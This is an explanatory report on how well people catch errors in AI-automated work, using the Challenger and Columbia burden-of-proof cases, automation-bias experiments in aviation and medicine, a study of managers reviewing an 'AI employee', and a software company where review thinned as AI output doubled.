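On the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, objected to a new temperature limit and warned that it might delay the launch until April. He could estimate the delay, but Boisjoly had no figure for the risk of launching. Yet 24 flights without a loss rule out only loss rates above about 12 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and none of those flights had taken off in such cold.

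The Rogers Commission found that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at NASA's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. It did not formally conclude that a reversed burden of proof caused the accident. It wrote that NASA appeared to be demanding proof of danger in a separate discussion about ice on the launch pad, but the ice was not the cause. George Hardy, a NASA official on the call, remembered an ordinary technical discussion. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reports the statistician Edward Tufte's argument that a full display of the existing O-ring data would probably have led to a different decision, but adds that it is unclear how much of that data anyone had collected in one place.

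The inquiry into Columbia did make the reversed burden a formal finding. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle's left wing during launch, and engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. They had to show a "mandatory" need for the pictures, which depended on how bad the damage was, but they wanted the pictures to find that out. Managers did not pursue the request. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. The board of inquiry reported that August that managers had required engineers to prove the shuttle unsafe, instead of requiring proof that it was safe. The report's chapter comparing Columbia with Challenger describes the same reversal in both cases. The sociologist Diane Vaughan wrote most of that chapter, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

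If a company stops reviewing payments and later asks for evidence that errors are getting through, it may have none, because the reviews were how it found errors.

### Where the comparison with office work fails

Chemical Processing's *Challenger Disaster 40 Years Later* advised readers to require positive proof of safety before going ahead. That is good advice for a rocket or a chemical plant, but an office that followed it for every task would automate very little. A launch is a single, irreversible decision that puts lives at risk, and NASA could have delayed Challenger until a warmer day. A company processing thousands of invoices can often recover a wrong payment, and it can try the AI agent on a small batch first.

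Thiokol's engineers also had a specific reason to worry about one flight, whereas a manager defending the clerk's job usually has no particular invoice in mind. The shuttle cases are more like the situation of a clerk who thinks a supplier's new bank details look wrong, but whose company will hold the payment only if the clerk can prove fraud by five o'clock.

Governments also hold inquiries into disasters, not into delays that proved needless or launches that succeeded despite an engineer's objections. Challenger and Columbia show how a reversed burden of proof can contribute to a disaster, but not how often it does.

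### How checks weaken without a decision

A check can also lose its value without anyone proposing to remove it. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, offered an explanation based on decades of research into industrial accidents. He pictured work as movement inside a space bounded by financial failure, a workload staff cannot bear, and the limit of safe performance.

Managers push for lower costs, which makes financial failure less likely, and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs, which makes overload less likely. Both pressures also tend to push the work towards the limit of what is safe. People vary their methods from day to day, and the variations that save money or effort tend to last.

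Rasmussen also explained why people may not notice. Hazardous systems usually have several defences, so nothing visible happens when one weakens. In the invoice office, the clerk might stop opening goods receipts because the agent has already matched them. The agent's developers might drop a test for duplicates because a clerk sees every payment. Each shortcut looks safe to the person taking it, but together they leave the office with no defence against duplicates. Rasmussen found this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, where people dealing separately with cargo, passengers, schedules and docking had each tried to save time or money.

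An individual reviewer has little reason to check carefully. In the example, a clerk who approved every file unread would be right 1,999 times out of 2,000 and would finish early. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that shallow review becomes rational, even for someone who means to be careful, when the harm from a missed defect feels remote. Requiring people to justify the time they spend on a task adds to the pressure to cut costs.

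Rasmussen preferred to show people where the limit lay and let them practise working near it, rather than have organisations keep every safeguard. He argued that this could be safer than demanding a wide margin that would wear away unpredictably. He thought safety campaigns worked only as long as someone kept up the pressure. Much of his evidence came from accidents, so his model explains the direction of the drift better than it predicts how far or how fast a particular office will move.

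### The victims of caution

There is a strong case against making automation prove itself first. Slow or mistaken human work also harms people, and those people can be even harder to identify. When a tired clerk pays the wrong amount, nobody files an AI incident report or records that an AI agent would have paid the right one. People who defend the old default can name the disasters that automation might cause, but they rarely count the human errors that continue while they wait for proof.

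Suppose clerks who match invoices by hand make a harmful error on 1 in every 500 invoices, while an AI agent makes one on 1 in every 2,000. The company requires the agent to process 6,000 test invoices without an error before it does any real matching. During the test, the clerks make about 12 harmful errors on the same invoices, and the agent would have made about three. The nine extra errors cost $180,000. The agent also has a 95 per cent chance of failing the test, so the company will probably keep using the clerks, who make four times as many errors.

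Caution of this kind can become permanent, because the count restarts with each new model and, as Starmer complained, an official who keeps a slow process seldom gets the blame for it. The statistical standard may also be too strict. The rule of three gives an upper limit, not a best estimate, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the overestimate compounds when analysts combine several probabilities. A company that used the upper limit for every stage of a payment would exaggerate the overall risk. Reviewers' time is also limited, and an hour spent on routine invoices can't be used to check changes of bank details, where a mistake might cost much more.

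But the company can let the agent do the matching from the first day and still have a person release the money. This would avoid many of the clerks' matching errors, catch some of the agent's, and provide evidence about both.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) compares similar options in a simulation of SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, where payment errors already occur without AI. If AI flags 60 per cent of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions reach the target when staff review only the flagged cases, and 25 do when staff combine this with ordinary review. The combined approach still does better if AI flags every detectable error, with 27 jurisdictions reaching the target compared with 21. These results depend on assumed rates of detection and correction, but they show how AI could reduce existing errors without replacing the reviews that find what it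 misses.

The case for removing the clerk is stronger when the review itself does harm, for example because people wait weeks for money they need, or because the reviewer introduces more errors than they correct. Someone has to decide whether it would be worse to remove a good check or keep a poor one. In the invoice example, either mistake costs an average of $1 per case. The two would feel different to the finance director, because keeping the poor clerk wastes a steady amount, while removing the good one leads to an occasional $20,000 error. A company that keeps a poor check can also go on measuring it, but one that removes a good check may stop finding the errors that would reveal its mistake.

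Lijo gives a reason to lean towards caution when errors are common and serious enough to make checking worthwhile. In his model, finding an error takes five minutes on average. A worker who believes the AI is ten times as reliable as it really is can lose 33.5 minutes per task, including the later consequences of missed errors. One who believes it is ten times less reliable than it is loses about seven. Lijo also ran an experiment in which one AI checked another's work. When he told the reviewer that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment did not test human reviewers. And if errors are rare or minor enough, trusting the AI too little becomes the worse mistake in the model, because it wastes time on every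 task, while a worker who trusts the AI too much loses nothing by not checking.

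## How reliably do people catch errors in automated work?

In the invoice example, a clerk who catches half of the agent's harmful errors is worth keeping, but one who catches 30 per cent costs more than the check saves. In experiments, people reviewing automated work have caught from about 20 per cent to more than 80 per cent of errors. The rate varies with the kind of error, the reviewer's experience and how the advice is presented, so a company can't assume that its own clerks will match the rate in a published study.

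### Omission, commission and attention

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem that the system did not flag, as when a clerk overlooks a short delivery because the agent did not list it. They make a commission error when they act on the system's wrong advice, as when a clerk refuses a valid invoice because the agent marked it as a duplicate, although the documents show that it isn't.

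Complacency is a related problem, in which people monitor a system too little because it usually works. Researchers had mostly studied it separately from automation bias until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explained both in terms of limited attention. Complacency appears when someone has several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A clerk who skims the agent's summary while on the phone with a supplier isn't necessarily lazy. If this account is right, having fewer things to do at once will probably help that clerk more than a reminder to be careful.

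Much of the early evidence came from aviation. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues in which 80 students flew a basic flight simulator, half with an automated aid and half with instruments alone. Students with the aid often missed events it failed to report, while those with only instruments did much better on the same events. The aid modestly improved performance when it worked properly, according to *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report from the same line of research.

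Trained pilots made these errors too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots of aircraft with computerised displays tended to "remember" signs they had expected to see, even when the signs had been absent. A reviewer's sincere statement that the documents matched is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer looked at them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss what the equipment missed (omission errors) and to follow its wrong directions (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

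### Checking figures from company reports

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a much larger recent experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, used a task close to the invoice clerk's. The researchers paid 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. For each figure, workers saw a table of greenhouse-gas emissions and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each worker checked ten figures, and the results cover only the last seven, four of which were wrong.

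The workers caught 82 per cent of the errors in which digits were wrong and about 77 per cent of those in which the value came from the wrong year or category in the table. But they caught only 31 per cent of the errors in which a value broke the rules for what counted as a valid figure, even though a tutorial had explained the rules and every screen repeated them. In one table the AI's value was correct, but seeing this required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21 per cent of workers judged the value correctly.

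By analogy, an invoice clerk might catch most transposed digits but miss most shipping charges that the contract doesn't allow. An ordinary program can also catch transposed digits by comparing two numbers, so people may be most reliable at catching the errors the company least needs them to catch.

The experiment had no group that worked without the AI's values, so it shows how many errors the workers missed but not how many they would have avoided by reading the tables unaided. Some of the tables may have been too hard for people with no background in emissions accounting.

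### Doctors who received wrong advice

A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. As *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70 per cent of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

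Doctors given sound recommendations ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for doctors whose recommendations included errors. The lower figure averages three cases with misleading recommendations and three with sound ones. If the second group did as well as the first on the sound cases, they got only about 62 per cent of the misleading ones right. The course did not stop errors in the recommendations from misleading doctors, but because everyone had taken it, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

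Citations can make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 doctors in dermatology with CORA, a system that looks up medical sources and cites them. The doctors answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

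In 48 decisions, the doctor was initially right and CORA was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of these (64.6 per cent). They did so in only 8 of the 23 decisions where they thought at least one source supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 23 of the 25 where they thought none did. Relying on citations was generally reasonable, because CORA was right far more often when its sources seemed to support it, but it left the doctors exposed to errors that looked well sourced. The numbers are small, and the grouping depends on the doctors' own ratings of the sources, so harder questions may account for some of the difference.

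Dratsch and colleagues found a larger effect in an experiment that Sánchez (2026) appraises in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

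The source of the advice may matter less than the term "automation bias" implies. Sánchez describes another experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. It reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Some of the effect may therefore be ordinary deference to advice when the answer is uncertain. A clerk might defer in the same way to a senior colleague's note on an invoice.

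### Problems the system does not flag

When an AI misses something, it gives the reviewer nothing to disagree with. In an eye-tracking study in Sánchez's review, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service each read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI failed to mark, the median reader found 71 per cent unaided and 39 per cent with the AI. The study compared the same readers on the same cases, so it gives a more direct estimate of the harm than the emissions experiment. However, it was small, and the researchers had chosen a set of cases with an unusually high number of errors.

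One remedy is for an AI to withhold its prediction when it is unsure, so that people decide those cases without advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that this reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more conditions that were present. This may be because people take the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong. An invoice agent that leaves the comments box empty when it is unsure could mislead a clerk in the same way.

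| Experiment | Reviewers | What they had to catch | Share they caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online workers | Wrong digits | 82% |
| | | Value from the wrong year or category | 77% |
| | | Value that broke the rules | 31% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Wrong grade suggested for a mammogram | 19.8% to 45.5%, higher with experience |
| Eye-tracking study | 10 breast-screening readers | Cancers the AI did not mark | 39%, against 71% unaided |
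| Chanda and colleagues | 46 doctors | Wrong answer after giving the right one | 64.6% |

### What makes people check more or less carefully

The effort of disagreeing has a modest but measurable effect. In the emissions experiment, half of the workers had to enter the correct value when they marked the AI's value as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. Those with the extra step reported fewer errors. They accepted more wrong values, the result highlighted in the paper's abstract, but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent compared with 66, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors.

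One check can be worse than another even when both are equally accurate. The experiment counted a missed error and a needless correction as equally bad. In the invoice example, a missed error costs $20,000, while a needless query might take a phone call. An approval screen that requires a written explanation for each refusal could therefore cost the company money even if its clerks were right just as often.

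A reviewer's attitude to AI was more consistently linked to performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers completed a survey about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. The link between favouring AI and missing errors held after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time on the task. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may also have differed in other ways. Still, a company that assigns reviewing to its keenest AI users may be choosing people who miss more errors.

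*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined how time pressure affected pathologists judging whether a tissue sample passed a threshold for its share of tumour cells. They changed a correct judgement to match wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so 7 per cent is not the share of wrong suggestions that they accepted. These reversals were no more common under time pressure, but those made under time pressure left the pathologists' estimates further from the truth. There were too few cases for a formal statistical test.

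Psychologists would also expect people to check less well if they see an AI's answer before forming their own, because a first answer tends to anchor later judgement. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order matters in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, using 70 American doctors and a customised GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent, those who gave their own first scored 82 per cent, and those using conventional resources scored 75 per cent. The difference between the two orders could easily be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who gave their own first.

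This result weakens the case for always making people answer first, but the AI's advice in the trial was usually good, so anchoring on it would often have helped. The doctors in Chanda's study did answer first, and they still gave up about a third of their correct answers when CORA was wrong.

Everett and colleagues also found that the doctor's diagnoses could influence the AI's. In a sample of cases where the doctor had gone first, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time. When the AI went first, the figure was 3 per cent. A company that uses an AI to check a clerk's decision would get a more independent opinion by withholding that decision until the AI has given its own.

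Making people accountable has had mixed results. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect from telling some pilots that they would have to answer for their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, and careful people may simply be more likely to feel accountable. OpenAI's rule on merged code may therefore do little if the named person doesn't feel responsible.

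Offering a bonus did not help in the emissions experiment, where half of the workers could win 75 pence for finishing in the top tenth. The bonus may have been too small, or the workers may already have been doing their best. Whether the AI's first three values were all correct or all wrong also made no difference.

Explanations are another common remedy. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy. Visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. An explanation helps a reviewer only if it makes wrong answers easier to tell from right ones. If it makes both more persuasive, the reviewer may check less.

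### When people trust AI too little

People also reject good advice. In 171 decisions, Chanda's doctors had the wrong answer and saw the right one from CORA, but they switched to it in only 110. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), an experiment with 373 members of the public, people wrongly dismissed accusations that an AI made with confidence. Reluctance to accuse someone because of an AI's judgment may be decent, but in a fraud check it would let some fraud through.

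A trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, found that doctors gained little from access to a model that outperformed them. Fifty doctors worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

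Reviewers therefore can't solve the problem by distrusting everything. A clerk in the invoice office who refused every payment would catch every harmful error, but no supplier would be paid.

### Do people lose the skill to check?

People can also miss errors because they no longer know how to find them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument in 1983, when factories and power stations were automating their control rooms. Mitchell and colleagues restate what she called an irony of automation: the more a system can do, the less its operators practise and the less they know about what is happening, so they are least prepared to intervene when it matters most.

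When an agent handles routine invoices, the clerk is left with the unusual ones, which require the most knowledge of suppliers and contracts. Clerks gain that knowledge through the routine work they no longer do. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who learn a job with AI from the start may never develop the skills.

Colonoscopy allows a test of the argument, because doctors can use AI in some examinations and not in others. The AI marks possible growths on the video from a camera inside the bowel. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez appraises, followed 19 doctors experienced in colonoscopy at four centres in Poland. It compared the examinations they performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those they performed without AI in the three months after.

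The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 unassisted examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

But the researchers did not assign examinations to the two periods at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed in those months. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients and still found a decline, but they could not rule out the effect of other differences. They also could not tell whether the doctors had lost skill or had changed their habits, for example by looking less carefully after getting used to prompts.

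A Norwegian trial found no comparable loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 per cent before AI and 27.2 per cent after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9 per cent before and 36.3 per cent after, but that rise was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

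The Polish study measured doctors working without AI while they still used it in other examinations, whereas the Norwegian study measured doctors who had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. If so, a company could return to manual checking after an agent failed, although its clerks might perform poorly at first. But clerks in an AI-first office work with the agent every day, so their situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors.

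The Norwegian result is also compatible with a real decline. Its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall in detection rate from 28.3 to about 23 per cent. AI had not improved these doctors' detection rate while they were using it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The trial did not count small polyps and used only one AI product. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase. Between the start and the end, the detection rate rose for five of the 13 doctors, fell for six and stayed about the same for two.

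### From experiments to months of real work

Experiments can make people look worse at checking than they are in their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from an online marketplace on tasks in which they had no stake. When specialists did tasks that matched their real work, the evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent. A clerk who must explain a wrong payment to a supplier has more reason to read the file than an online worker paid a few pounds for the task.

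Experiments can also make people look better at catching errors than they are, because errors are so common in them. Four of the seven scored values in the emissions experiment were wrong, as were 12 of 40 mammogram suggestions. At the invoice agent's rate of 1 in 2,000, a clerk who reads 100 files a day would encounter a harmful error about every 20 working days, and would have little recent experience of errors to make them suspect the next file. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test how people check when errors are that rare.

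Total harm is also limited when errors are rare, even if reviewers miss many of them. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial with pathologists in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3 per cent). Accuracy fell after AI advice in 32 observations, but it improved more often than it fell. Only 12 observations met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

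The best evidence from routine work comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening that Sánchez reviews. It randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to screening in which radiologists had AI support or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each examination. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and their reading workload was 44 per cent lower with AI. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group, which suggests that the lighter workload did not lead radiologists to miss more cancers. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

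MASAI is consistent with the experiments in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions, because it measured the combined performance of people and AI, including all the cases in which the AI was right. Radiologists could miss many of the AI's errors and still find more cancers overall if those errors were rare and the AI pointed out enough cancers that they would otherwise have overlooked. A good overall result therefore doesn't show what share of the AI's errors radiologists catch, or how much protection they would provide if the AI got worse.

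Staff may not notice if a system performs badly from the start. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, researchers who later checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors and nurses saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't calculate either figure. Similarly, an invoice clerk who catches a wrong payment can't tell from that file whether the agent's error rate has doubled since last month.

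## How does an AI-first workplace change the way people review?

An employer affects how carefully people check an AI's work by what it calls the AI, how much work it sends each reviewer and which results it rewards. A randomised experiment has tested the effect of the name. Researchers also have detailed records of what happened to review as volume rose at a company that ordered its engineers to double their output. There is much less evidence on rewards.

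### An employee called ALEX-3

Some companies give an AI agent a name, a job description and a place on the organisation chart. Researchers at Boston University and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, and 23 per cent said their organisation listed AI agents on a chart of its staff or workflows (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026, *Putting AI on the Org Chart*). The paper describes an imaginary agent of this kind called Heath Ledger. It is much like the agent in the invoice example, except that it has a name and monthly performance reviews. A human manager still has to approve payments before they go out.

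The experiment did not test an AI-first policy, and a company can give an AI a job title without having one. But under such a policy, a manager who can't show that a vacancy needs a person may well give the work to an agent, and the agent may get the job title too.

After the survey, 857 of the managers took part in the experiment, and the researchers analysed the 813 who passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. Finance managers got budgets and the others got job descriptions. Managers in the same field saw the same documents, but the researchers randomly varied who they said had written them. One group read that they themselves had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Another read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee that reported to them and appeared on their department's chart. The rest read that the author was Alex,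 a human employee in the same position.

The main measure of performance was a score called F1, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a manager's flags that marked real errors. Recall, or the catch rate, is the share of real errors that the manager flagged.

The managers then decided whether to ask for another reviewer. Those who asked gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Finally, the managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and the organisation's leaders.

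### No effect overall, and a large one in a minority

Across the whole sample, calling the author an AI employee made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. Managers caught 41 per cent of the errors when they thought an AI tool had written the drafts, and almost the same share when they thought the author was ALEX-3 or Alex. All of them regularly reviewed documents of this kind, and about two-thirds were directors, vice-presidents or executives, but they still missed nearly six errors in ten, although the time limit was tight.

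The results were different for managers whose own organisations already listed AI agents on a chart.

| Measure | All managers: AI tool | All managers: change with "AI employee" | AI already on the chart: AI tool | AI already on the chart: change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 41% | Less than 1 point | 37% | −7 points |
| F1 score | 0.48 | Less than 0.01 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
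| Asked for another reviewer | 46% | +3 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility given to self | 59% | −2 points | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility given to the AI | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

The 16 per cent fall in error-catching that Wiles and colleagues describe is a relative fall in the F1 score. The catch rate alone fell by about 19 per cent, from 37 to 30 per cent. Requests for another reviewer rose by 44 per cent.

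Managers in this minority who believed a human had written the drafts did not catch fewer errors or ask for more help, so delegation alone doesn't explain the pattern. In the survey, 66 per cent of managers in this minority said they reviewed AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59 per cent of managers elsewhere.

### Whose mistake is it?

The researchers explain this by saying that a job title changes whose work managers feel they are signing. People regard what they produce with a tool as their own work, so they check it before putting their name to it, but they regard an employee's draft and its mistakes as the employee's. In an interview for Human Resources Director's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (2026), Wiles said that people normally blame themselves for an error in a spreadsheet, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might eventually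 start to blame it instead.

Some workplaces already attribute mistakes to AI rather than to people. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass reports that one manager told researchers that when something went wrong, people asked why Kevin, an AI agent, had made a mistake. Another manager said that an error was "not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

A company can retrain, warn or dismiss Alex, but ALEX-3 has no pay or career to lose, so the responsibility a manager gives up passes to something that can't answer for it. The job title had an effect only on managers whose organization chart already included AI. The researchers think this is because those managers found the idea of an AI employee credible, while the others saw ALEX-3 as just a story in an experiment.

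The manager may also be wrong about who will get the blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) concludes that pairing an employee with an AI can lead people to hold the employee more responsible, even when this is unfair. If both papers are right, a manager who signs ALEX-3's budget may feel less responsible for it but get more of the blame.

Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for its mistakes. This recommendation follows from her explanation, but the experiment didn't test it. The experiment measured managers' sense of responsibility after the review, so it can't show that feeling less responsible caused them to miss errors.

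### Does a second reviewer make up the difference?

Many of the extra requests for help came from managers who needed it. In organisations with AI on the org chart, describing the AI as an "AI employee" made managers about 17 percentage points more likely to choose correctly under the ticket rules. The correct choice was to ask for help if they had missed most of the errors and not to ask if they had caught most of them.

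The experiment ended before anyone carried out a second review, but its effect can be roughly estimated. Suppose a second reviewer catches 37 per cent of the errors the first one leaves. Managers who think they are checking a tool's drafts catch 37 per cent of the errors themselves and send half of the batches on for a second review, so the two reviewers together catch about 49 per cent. Managers who think the author is an AI employee catch 30 per cent and send 72 per cent of the batches on, which also brings the total to about 49 per cent. In the second case, the company needs 44 per cent more second reviews to catch about the same share of errors.

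If the second reviewer also thinks of the drafts as an AI employee's work and catches only 30 per cent, the total falls to 45 per cent. Even that may be too high, because the calculation assumes the two people don't tend to miss the same errors. In the flight-simulator experiments, two-person crews missed as much as people working alone.

### How far to trust a subgroup

If 23 per cent of the 813 managers worked in organisations with AI on the org chart, only about 60 managers from those organisations saw each description. The accuracy results are based on even fewer, because 100 of the 813 managers submitted no documents. The "AI employee" description changed the F1 score by 0.084 more in these organisations than elsewhere, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.16, so the effect could be negligible or about twice the estimate. There is stronger evidence that requests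 for help increased. The evidence for a shift in responsibility is weaker and not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

Researchers who divide a sample in enough ways will eventually find a difference by chance, so it matters whether they chose the division in advance. In January, Bedard (2026) registered the trial reported in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*. The public part of the registration names the outcomes and the characteristics used to balance the groups, but it doesn't mention organisation charts, and the full analysis plan is not public. According to *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Heil, 2026), a blog post about a later version of the paper, the division by organisation chart was not the main one the researchers had registered.

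Organisations that put AI on the organisation chart are also larger than those that don't, and more of their participants held the lowest of the three management ranks. Wiles and colleagues tested whether company size, working in the technology industry or using AI every day produced the same pattern. None did, but a difference they didn't measure might have. The descriptions also differed in more than the job title. Finance managers read that they had only recently started using the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 was described as having been on the team for six months. People may check a new tool more carefully whatever it is called, though this would not by itself explain why the effect appeared in only one group.

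BCG's summary of *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) says that managers found 18 per cent fewer errors when the AI was presented as an employee, but omits that this applied only to a minority of them. The experiment gives a company that already has AI on its organisation chart a reason to test its own reviewers, but it doesn't show that giving AI a job title makes managers in general less careful.

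### Twice the code and the same number of comments

Software companies keep unusually good records of who checked what. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, which colleagues can read, question and approve before someone merges the change.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per person within 12 months. The order did not require anyone to justify human work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the unnamed company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

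The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers estimate that developers' own use of AI multiplied their output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and the researchers could not tell how much of it also came from AI.

The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

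| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| A review by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If people had kept reading as closely as before, they should have commented on more pull requests as they reviewed more of them, unless the code had improved. The steady number of pull requests with comments looks more like a limit on how much careful reviewing people could fit into a month. Approval without comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code, though, because a careful reviewer may find nothing to object to.

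The reviewers don't seem to have been more lenient with AI's code. After the order, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to a decision, even allowing for their size. Review became thinner for all code, so workload is a more likely explanation than automation bias, which would be expected to reduce scrutiny of AI's work in particular.

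The company also did not clear the backlog by reviewing faster. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of merged changes with written comments took more than about 63 hours to go from first draft to merging. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Company-wide averages did not show this because a growing share of changes skipped the review queue. Late in the study, the company started sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

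### What a revert rate cannot show

Quality did not visibly fall when humans commented less. Programmers can revert a change that causes trouble by submitting another that undoes it. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end of the study than at the beginning, and the share did not rise when a developer started using AI. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than a new feature there.

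The absence of a jump in reverts is good evidence for the company's approach, because reverts should have jumped if the lost human comments had been stopping many serious and obvious faults. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught those faults instead, the new code had fewer of them, or human comments had rarely been about such faults.

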